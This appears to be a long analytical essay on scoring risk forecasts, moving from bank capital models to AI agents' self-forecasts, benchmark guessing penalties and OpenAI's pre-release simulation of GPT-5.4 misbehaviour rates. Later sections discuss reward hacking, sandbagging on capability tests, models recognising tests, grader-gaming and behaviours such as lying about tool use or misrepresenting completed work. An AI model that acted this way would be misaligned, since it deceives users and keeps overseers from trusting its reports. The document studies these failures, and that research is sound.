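The evidence of bias is stronger for forecasts of loan defaults. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied a 2007 reform that let German banks use their own estimates of a borrower's probability of default within a year to calculate the capital they had to hold against a loan. Of the 1,603 banks in the study, 45 chose to do so. Supervisors approved these banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some estimates that affected its capital requirement and others that didn't. A firm that borrowed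 from two banks could have one estimate of each kind, although both banks were forecasting the same event.

For the same firm in the same year, default estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. They were also less accurate, averaging 1.8% from 2008 to 2012, while 2.1% to 3.0% of those borrowers defaulted each year. The other estimates averaged 2.6%, and 1.9% to 2.6% of those borrowers defaulted each year. The bias was largest for the borrowers rated safest, where a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital. Banks gave the safest quarter of these loans an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that, using actual default rates, the banks would have needed another 34.7 billion euros of capital for the unsecured part of the loans, 76% more than the rules required.

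The bias came mainly from loans made after the reform, rather than from banks lowering their estimates for existing borrowers once a model was approved, which supervisors would probably have noticed. Interest rates were higher on the loans whose estimates affected capital, at 8.8% compared with 7.9%, and Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that banks knew about the risk. An innocent explanation for the bias is that the bank with the most optimistic view of a firm tends to win its business, so banks end up with the borrowers they have misjudged. But a bank that thought a borrower unusually safe should have charged it less. The evidence of intent is still weaker than the evidence of bias, because the researchers had to infer the interest rates from company accounts and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

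### Cautious forecasts and slow models

Banks have also overstated their risk. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, examined daily forecasts from five large American banks. Before June 2007, the average VaR was roughly twice the loss that the banks exceeded on 1% of days, and losses almost never exceeded VaR. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, had suggested that supervisors' asymmetric penalties were one cause of such caution. A bank that overstates its VaR needs more capital but stays out of the yellow zone. That trade may be worthwhile only when capital is plentiful, so the same rules could lead banks to overstate risk in good times and understate it in bad ones.

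During the financial crisis, all five banks had too many exceptions, which came in clusters. O'Brien and Szerszen attribute this to models that adapted slowly. The banks estimated VaR from one to five years of market data, so long calm periods outweighed the recent turmoil. A statistical model that responded faster to changes in volatility had fewer exceptions, and they did not cluster.

Slow models probably explain most of the general rise in exceptions. They explain less of what Begley and colleagues found, because that study compared banks within the same quarter. Still, some banks' models were slower than others, and two of the five hardly adjusted at all. If the banks with the slowest models also lost the most capital, they would have had more exceptions without any intent to mislead. That objection doesn't apply to the German study, which compared different banks' assessments of the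 same borrower in the same year.

### The current rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has since revised the rules, though it notes that they bind banks only once each country puts them into law. Under the capital chapter of its *Internal models approach*, the requirement now depends on expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of losses. Banks must calculate it for the most damaging 12 months in a record going back at least to 2007, so a few calm years no longer produce a low figure.

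The backtest has changed less. According to the backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, supervisors still count exceptions to a bank-wide one-day 99% VaR. The multiplier is now 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone (formerly yellow), and 2.00 in the red zone, so the maximum penalty is still an increase of one third. The VaR forecast that supervisors score is not the forecast that determines the capital requirement.

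The new rules close a loophole in how banks measured their losses. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks had tested their models against results that included fees and trading during the day, neither of which VaR covers. A bank with a VaR of $50 million that lost $52 million on its positions and earned $5 million in fees would have recorded a loss of $47 million and no exception. Banks must now leave out fees, and a day with missing data counts as an exception.

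Each trading desk must also pass its own backtest. A desk with more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 to a 97.5% VaR, must switch from the bank's model to the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators. The first limit is lenient. A desk whose 99% VaR covers only 95% of days would stay within it about 52% of the time, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's 1996 probabilities. The committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* (RWA means risk-weighted assets) requires banks that use their own models to calculate the standardised requirement as well, which lets supervisors see how much the models reduce required capital.

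### Losses far beyond the forecast

Supervisors can score VaR because results arrive every day and people outside the bank set the test and the penalties in advance, whereas AI developers largely set their own thresholds. Supervisors also avoid most of the censoring that maintenance engineers face, because holding more capital doesn't prevent a trading loss and the bank still sees whether its forecast was right. Even if traders sell risky positions after a warning, the bank can calculate what the previous evening's positions would have lost, and current rules require it to do so every day.

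But capital exists mainly for losses much larger than the ones the backtest counts. At a multiplier of 3, the original requirement was about 9.5 times the one-day VaR. With a VaR of 50 million dollars, a loss of 51 million and a loss of 500 million each count as one exception. The committee told supervisors in 1996 to worry more about the larger one, but only the number of exceptions determines the multiplier. A proper score for a 99% VaR of v, when the loss is x, would be

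v + 100 × (x − v) if x is greater than v, and v otherwise.

Lower scores are better, and a bank gets its lowest expected score by reporting the loss it actually expects to exceed on 1% of days. In millions of dollars, the smaller loss would score 150 and the larger one 45,050.

In the years between crises, even this score would reveal little about them. A ten-day loss with a probability of 1 in 1,000 occurs about once every 40 years, so supervisors face the same shortage of failures as NASA did. From 2002 to 2006, the banks that Begley and colleagues studied averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter, a seventh of the expected number. From 2007 to 2009 they averaged 1.52. *Exceptions to the rule*, an article on the trade website Risk.net, concluded from the crisis that exceptions can't be used to predict which banks will fail. O'Brien and Szerszen's direct estimates of the average size of losses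 beyond VaR were reasonably close before the crisis and too low during it.

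## AI agents: predicting failure during a task

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, such as searching the web or editing a file, and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. Agents are the use of AI most similar to maintenance. Operators give them thousands of similar tasks, an automatic check often shows within minutes whether a task succeeded, and a second attempt or a human's help usually costs less than a failure. Researchers can also run the same task with and without a precaution to see what the precaution changed. Airlines can't do that with an engine, so censoring is a much bigger problem for them.

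### Warnings from a critic model

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tests a common precaution, in which a second language model, the critic, monitors the agent and estimates the probability that the task will fail. If the estimate exceeds 0.6, the system intervenes in one of two ways. Rollback undoes the agent's last action and lets the agent try again. Append leaves the action in place and adds a message warning of likely failure. The agent can take up to 15 actions per task, and the system can intervene up to three times.

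The researchers trained the critic, a small model, on 7,636 steps from earlier tasks, each labeled with whether its task eventually succeeded. The critic reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. This means that a randomly chosen step from a failing task had a 94% chance of getting a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen step from a successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, so 0.94 looks excellent.

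The researchers tested the critic on three agents and three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions that require combining facts from several texts, GAIA has tasks for a general assistant with web access and other tools, and ALFWorld has household chores in a simulated home. They trained the critic only on data from HotPotQA and GAIA. The last column of the table covers four versions of the system: rollback and append, each with and without a correction to the critic's probabilities.

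| Benchmark | Agent | Success without the critic | Success with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
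| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no version of the critic improved any agent's success rate. Rollback cut MiniMax's success rate on HotPotQA from 64% to 38%. The only clear gain was 2.8 percentage points for Qwen on ALFWorld, where it had been failing 94% of the time.

The interventions turned success into failure only on tasks the agent would otherwise have completed within its first two steps. In one case, Qwen immediately gave the right answer to a question about a Cantonese slang term, "Gweilo". After three interventions, it answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling the question asked for. Often the first warning led an agent to drop a correct answer and start searching, which set off more warnings until it ran out of steps. The share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax left unanswered rose from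 3% to 46%.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the result depends mainly on how well an agent copes with interruption, and less on the critic's accuracy. A critic with 14 billion parameters ranked steps no better than the original with 0.6 billion, and no intervention threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 brought Qwen back to its unaided score on HotPotQA. But only a false alarm can ruin a run that would have succeeded. The researchers calculate that perfect warnings would have raised MiniMax's score from 64% to 68%, so false alarms account for the entire loss.

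The critic also raised far more false alarms than its AUROC suggests. In one run of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen would have completed 58 without help, yet 78 tasks received all three interventions, including at least 36 of those 58. Some of the later warnings may have been justified, because the first intervention had already led the agent into error. Qwen's success rate was 51% with the critic and 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random steps.

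*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) points to a possible explanation. Agents that fail tend to take more steps, so a forecaster can rank steps well using only how long the task has been running. Hathidara reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 on three benchmarks with just the step number and the length of the agent's output. The step number alone was useless over the first three steps. If Vasudev and colleagues' critic relied on the same cue, its AUROC would be high overall but much lower in the first two steps, where the interventions caused harm.

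### When intervention helps

Vasudev and colleagues derive a simple rule for whether to use a critic at all. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without it. Of those tasks, the interventions rescue a share r, the recovery rate. Of the tasks that would have succeeded, they ruin a share d, the disruption rate. The change in the success rate is therefore

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only when

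p > d/(r + d).

In the Qwen run on HotPotQA, 42 tasks failed without the critic. The interventions rescued 7 of them, so r was 0.17, and ruined 11 of the other 58, so d was 0.19. The threshold is 0.53, above the failure rate of 0.42, and Qwen succeeded on four fewer tasks with the critic than without it.

For ALFWorld, the researchers ran a pilot on 50 tasks with Qwen. The failure rate was 0.89, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56. The failure rate was above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or 0.82, so the rule favoured intervention. The predicted gain was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points.

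The formula only counts rescued and ruined tasks, so applying it to the pilot's own rates has to reproduce the pilot's gain, which was 4.7 points before rounding. It becomes a forecast only when someone applies r and d to new tasks. In the full evaluation, Qwen failed 94% of the time. At that failure rate, the pilot's r and d imply a gain of about 8 points, which is in the right direction but too large, since the best version gained 2.8 points.

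One reason is that an agent that rarely succeeds provides little evidence about the disruption rate d. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 attempts and 16 successes, 9 of which the interventions ruined, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Such an agent's frequent failures make r easier to estimate.

The threshold d/(r + d) has the same structure as C/L, the failure probability above which a precaution is worth taking. Suppose a completed task is worth 1. Interrupting a task that was going well then loses d on average, and leaving a failing task alone gives up r. Both thresholds are the regret of a false alarm divided by the sum of the regrets of a false alarm and a missed failure. For the pumps, a needless overhaul cost C and a missed failure cost an extra L − C, so the threshold is C/(C + L − C), or C/L.

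The pumps' threshold was only 0.10 because an overhaul always worked and cost a tenth as much as a breakdown. On ALFWorld, an interruption rescued about one failing task in eight and ruined more than half of those that would otherwise have succeeded. Interrupting an agent with a warning takes almost no computing time, but at those rates it risks a lot of harm for a small chance of rescue.

The plant also applied its threshold to each pump's forecast, whereas Vasudev and colleagues compare their threshold with the average failure rate to decide whether to switch the critic on. Their d already includes the critic's mistakes, because the system can ruin a task only by intervening. A critic with no false alarms would have a d of zero and would never reduce the success rate. An operator therefore has to measure r and d again after changing the critic, the agent or the type of task.

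A less disruptive precaution is to let the agent finish the task twice and choose the better result. On HotPotQA, always choosing correctly would raise success by 7 to 11 points, compared with 4 to 8 for perfectly timed interruptions. When one attempt succeeded and the other failed, the critic picked the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen, too few cases to show whether it can choose reliably.

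### Agents that forecast their own success

An operator could instead ask the agent for a forecast before giving it the task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that models overestimate their chances of success and then take on work they should decline. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts before, during and after 100 difficult software repairs. Each forecast came from a separate session of the model that did the repair, and that session could read the code but not run it.

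Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before starting averaged a 99% chance of success, but it completed only 22% of the repairs. If each success earned a dollar and each failure cost one, as in Barkan and colleagues' contracts, accepting every repair would have lost 56 cents per task, while declining them all would have lost nothing.

Seeing the finished work helped very little. After reviewing the proposed repairs, the models' average estimates were still far too high.

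| Model | Average forecast after review | Actual success | AUROC before starting | AUROC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before starting than after seeing a solution, although the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, a model forecast a 45% chance of success before starting and correctly identified the main risk. After seeing the repair, the reviewer raised the forecast to 82%, but the repair failed.

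Forecasts during the work were no better as a signal to stop. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a repair to 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell slightly more on the repairs that succeeded than on those that failed. Handing the job to a human when confidence dropped would have interrupted successful repairs as well as failed ones.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, lowered its estimates. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad repairs, so the change didn't help an operator tell them apart, and a simple statistical correction of the original forecasts did better. The correction made GPT's forecasts almost perfectly calibrated but couldn't improve their ranking. With an AUROC of 0.58, most corrected forecasts would be close to the average success rate of 35%. An operator could learn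 from them that the agent usually fails on these tasks, but not which few tasks to give it.

Experience helps some models. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row and told it how each accepted one had turned out. By the fifth, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, the ideal share, and its profits rose. It had grown more cautious, which let it benefit from its limited ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones, though that ability had not improved. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Both models are old now, but Kaddour and colleagues found the same overconfidence in much newer ones.

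Hathidara tried training instead. At every step, the agent, a small model with 7 billion parameters, stated its chance of completing the task, and it earned a reward based on the Brier score of that forecast. On ALFWorld, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare. Giving the same low number every time would have closed the gap completely.

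Training greatly improved calibration but had a smaller effect on decisions. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after. But if an operator had used the forecasts to choose which half of the tasks to attempt, the agent would have succeeded on 35% to 36% of the chosen tasks, no better than the 36% before training.

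### Penalties for wrong answers

Many tests of AI models require only an answer, not a probability. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses none, guessing gives a higher average score than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines ten popular benchmarks, finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know", and argues that such grading encourages hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

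Its remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering brings an expected score of

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, apparently by mistake.) A target of 0 is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

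This is another form of decision loss. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1/(1 − t), so C/L is 1 − t. A target of 0.9 therefore gives the same threshold as the first pump example, a failure probability of 0.10. The paper acknowledges that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the task. A model can at least adapt its answers to a stated target, and one model may be best at every target. If the penalty is hidden, the test partly measures whether the model's caution happens to suit that penalty.

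Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, deducts 1 point for each wrong answer in its test of factual knowledge and nothing for declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the score as the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get right. This is in effect a guessing rate, because it measures how often a model that doesn't know the answer gives one anyway.

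Guessing rates differ greatly between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, guessed on 59% of the questions it did not get right, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a rate of 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it answered about 12% wrong, which is 57% of the questions it did not get right. Fable's guessing rate was therefore close to Astra's, but it led the ranking because it answered more questions correctly.

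Whether 12% is too many wrong answers depends on the penalty. If Fable gave the same answers at a target of 0.9, it would earn 79 points and lose 108, scoring −29, which is worse than declining every question. The two scores would be equal at a target of about 0.87. Fable might well decline more often if the instructions stated a higher target, but that would need a separate test.

Penalties can also change which model ranks first. In early September, before Artificial Analysis revised its questions, the firm reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, at 67%, but that GPT-6 Astra had the higher net score, by 44 to 43. Astra had fewer right answers, so it must have made fewer mistakes, and a higher penalty would have widened its lead. Its guessing rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy was 4 points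 higher than Sol's. OpenAI had evidently reduced the model's guessing without reducing its knowledge.

The guessing rate is a poor score by itself, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. It can also distort a combined score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's main index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to not guessing. Fable 5.2 answers 12% of the questions wrong and declines 9%, so its guessing rate is 57%. If it declined only 8% and answered the other 1% correctly, its higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index, but its guessing rate would rise to 60% and take away 0.14 points. The index would fall even though the model had become more useful. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer avoids this problem.

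### Training on the score

Scoring forecasts by the decisions they drive works well for AI agents because someone other than the agent can decide how much each outcome counts, check the results and collect hundreds of successes and failures. The score becomes harder to trust when developers train the agent on it, because the agent can learn to raise the score in ways that don't help the user.

Even a small change to the rewards can change the policy. Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, trained a coding agent to forecast the result of each action, such as whether a test would pass, and to say whether it trusted the forecast. They used the penalty t/(1 − t) for a wrong forecast that the agent had trusted, but also charged a fixed cost κ for withholding trust. If a correct trusted forecast earns 1 point, trusting now pays whenever

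q > t − κ(1 − t).

With a target of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining, the real threshold is 0.85, so the agent stops abstaining before its accuracy reaches the target, as Ge and colleagues note. Right-or-wrong grading has the same effect in an extreme form, and it gives a model trained on such tests a strong incentive to guess.

An agent can also make its forecast come true by failing on purpose. In Hathidara's main experiment, completing the task earned 1 point and the forecast earned up to 1 more, depending on its Brier score. Leaving aside some minor terms in the reward, an agent with a chance p of success that tries its best and forecasts honestly can expect 1 + p² points, while one that forecasts certain failure and then gives up gets exactly 1. If the forecast counted w times as much, trying would score higher only if w were less than 1/(1 − p). For a task with a 20% chance of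 success, giving up would score higher once w passed 1.25. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20% after training, so there is no sign that it learned to fail on purpose.

How the outcome is checked matters too. Work that only looks good is unlikely to pass software tests, but developers often use another AI model to grade work that has no clear right answer. In the review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If the same grader decides whether a forecast of success was correct, the agent's forecasts could be perfectly calibrated to the grader's ratings while the user still gets bad work.

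Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later that day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Its test evidently measures something different from the one on which Astra guessed 51% of the time, so neither rate contradicts that result. But a buyer who wants to know what a wrong answer will cost needs a test that the seller can't revise.

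A proper score reliably rewards honesty only if nothing else the forecaster values depends on the forecast. Suppose a user gives an agent any job for which it forecasts at least a 90% chance of success, and the agent's real chance on one job is 60%. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.6 worsens its expected Brier score by (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09. If the agent values getting the job more than that, for example because its training rewarded completed work, it does better by exaggerating. Banks had the same kind of incentive to understate their risk.

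Current models' overconfidence looks more like honest error, since the models that Barkan and colleagues tested acted on the odds they stated. A model hiding a lower estimate of its chances should have declined more of the contracts. That could change as models get better at forecasting their own success. Better forecasts would also help people who misuse models, as well as ordinary users. An agent carrying out a cyberattack, for example, could avoid the steps most likely to fail and expose it. A model could also score badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. To reach a chosen low score, it would have to predict which questions it could answer. Barkan and colleagues expect that an overconfident model would score noticeably below its target.

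Finally, running a task twice is only possible when failure does no lasting harm. Researchers can reset a simulated kitchen or a copy of a program, but nobody can recall an email that an agent has sent or a payment it has made. If an operator hands such a task to a human after a warning, the operator can't learn whether the agent would have failed, just as an airline that replaces an engine after a warning can't learn whether the engine would have failed.

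## OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts: misbehaviour rates predicted before release

Unlike agents, which forecast single tasks, developers forecast how often a whole model will misbehave. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Thinking before releasing it in ChatGPT in March 2026, and later compared the forecasts with the model's actual behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the forecast and actual rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which is enough for an outsider to rescore the forecasts by the decisions they could have led to.

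### Replaying conversations with a new model

Developers mostly test new models on difficult prompts, which they invent or pick because earlier models handled them badly. Such tests can reveal that a model is capable of some misbehaviour, but not how often ordinary users will meet it. Models can also recognize these tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 99% to 100% of conventional test cases as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a forecast of its misbehaviour rate based on test results will be too low.

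Deployment simulation starts from real conversations instead. It has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers settle the list of categories and the instructions for an AI grader, which then labels every reply. The share of replies it flags in a category is the forecast for that category.
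5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

For example, if the grader flags 25 of 100,000 simulated replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 hateful replies per 100,000 after release. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of simulated conversations to be tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

The method covers a single reply, so it leaves out how users react to the new model. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. A bigger limitation is that the researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out enterprise accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and software that uses OpenAI's API, so the rates don't include misuse through the API.

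Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate, extremism, sexual content involving minors, and help with violent or non-violent crimes. These eleven also include reinforcing a user's delusions and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception. For instance, the grader flags a fabricated fact when the model presents something as true even though its written reasoning indicates otherwise. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

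### Three hypotheses and two scores

Williams and colleagues preregistered the study, filing their predictions and methods in a public archive before looking at the results. One of their three hypotheses was that simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did.

Another prediction was that simulation would beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, a set of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI uses these prompts in launch decisions, but models fail on them far more often than in ordinary use. To convert one failure rate into the other, the researchers fitted a straight line for each category to the logarithms of the two rates, using only three earlier models, which is a weak basis for a forecast. For help with non-violent crimes, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000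 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4. Challenging Prompts also cover only nine of the 20 categories.

The last hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. The researchers assumed their audit would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample of roughly 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

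To compare forecasts, they used the logarithmic score. If the grader flags K of N real replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

Lower is better, and the score is strictly proper. For describing individual errors, the researchers used the multiplicative error, which is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller. Forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2 if the actual rate is 10. (They added half a case to every count so that they never had to divide by zero.)

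### Forecasts revised after the release

The researchers filed their first forecasts on March 6, 2026. They say this was before the release, although OpenAI's report on the model is dated March 5. They set aside real conversations from March 12 to 26 to check the forecasts. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they filed revised forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the actual rates until the next day. The revised forecasts are therefore a fair test of the method, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

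After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One was in the Challenging Prompts calculation, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the previous-rate baseline look bad.

| Forecasts | Better than previous rates (of 20 categories) | p-value | Better than Challenging Prompts (of 9 categories) | p-value |
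|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 11 | 0.64 | 7 | 0.13 |
| April 20 | 12 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 | 0.66 | 6 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least this large if each category's difference were equally likely to favour either forecast. Simulation never showed a convincing advantage over the previous rates. Its advantage over Challenging Prompts looked strong in April but borderline after the corrections. Williams and colleagues accept that the borderline result doesn't count as confirmation, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. Their record is more believable than a single clean result would have been, because both corrections hurt their own method and they published every stage.

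### What the simulation got right and wrong

The table gives the corrected figures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 | Simulation forecast | Previous rate, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 259.1 | 281.2 | 256.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
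| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 34.5 | 15.4 | 49.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 |
| Help with violent crimes | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
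| Help with non-violent crimes | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 8.3 | 12.1 | 16.0 |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Awareness of being tested | 2.2 | 2.7 | 10.3 |

The most favourable result was for predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases and the nine categories that Challenging Prompts cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Simulation was wrong only about sexual content, which it predicted would become rarer with GPT-5.2 but which became more common.

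This is good evidence that simulation picks up real changes, but 12 out of 13 overstates its accuracy. Only four of the 13 cases are from GPT-5.4, and the researchers worked out the other nine after the fact. They also selected the cases by how much the rate turned out to change, which nobody can know before a release. Across all 27 changes, large and small, simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. Three of the Challenging Prompts failures were ties on extremism, where every model passed every prompt.

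The forecast and actual rates for all three releases had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any sensible forecast would have a high correlation, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for using the previous rates as the forecast, with a median multiplicative error of about 1.5 for both.

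Three of the 20 categories largely decided the comparison on logarithmic score. Simulation did much worse than a forecast of no change from the previous rates on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. The differences in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. Simulation tended to do better where behaviour had changed a lot. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly automatic, because a forecast of no change has to be wrong wherever rates changed a lot.

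The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, with a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and an actual rate of 35.2. To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any gap came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Those differences explained most of the largest errors, including this one. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software generating the simulated replies worked differently from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since dealt with it.

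A developer can run the same check before a release by having the current model replay its own conversations. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, shows GPT-5.4's real and simulated rates side by side, calls the method experimental and warns of "sometimes significant biases". If the simulation gave a twentieth of the old model's real rate of calculator hacking, a low forecast for the new model would be unreliable.

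The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the researchers had predicted. This is reassuring only if the audit can detect new misbehaviour. The evidence that it can comes from one case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers showed afterwards that their audit would have caught it before that model's release. Calculator hacking was common, and a rarer or better hidden behaviour would be harder to find.

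Coding agents are harder to simulate than chats because one task may involve hundreds of commands that depend on files and networks. Letting an unreleased model run those commands on live systems could cause the damage the forecast is meant to predict, so the researchers had a second model simulate the response to each command. To test how realistic the simulations were, they gave another model a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

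### Rescoring the forecasts by decisions

Suppose a developer fixes a category of misbehaviour before release, by further training or an extra safeguard, whenever its forecast reaches some threshold per 100,000 replies. This is an illustration, not OpenAI's policy. A miss is a category whose forecast is below the threshold but whose actual rate reaches it, and a false alarm is the reverse. The last two columns of the table show regret if harm is proportional to the number of cases.

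| Threshold | Simulation | Previous rates | Regret, simulation | Regret, previous rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 misses, 1 false alarm | 1 miss, 2 false alarms | 29 | 12 |
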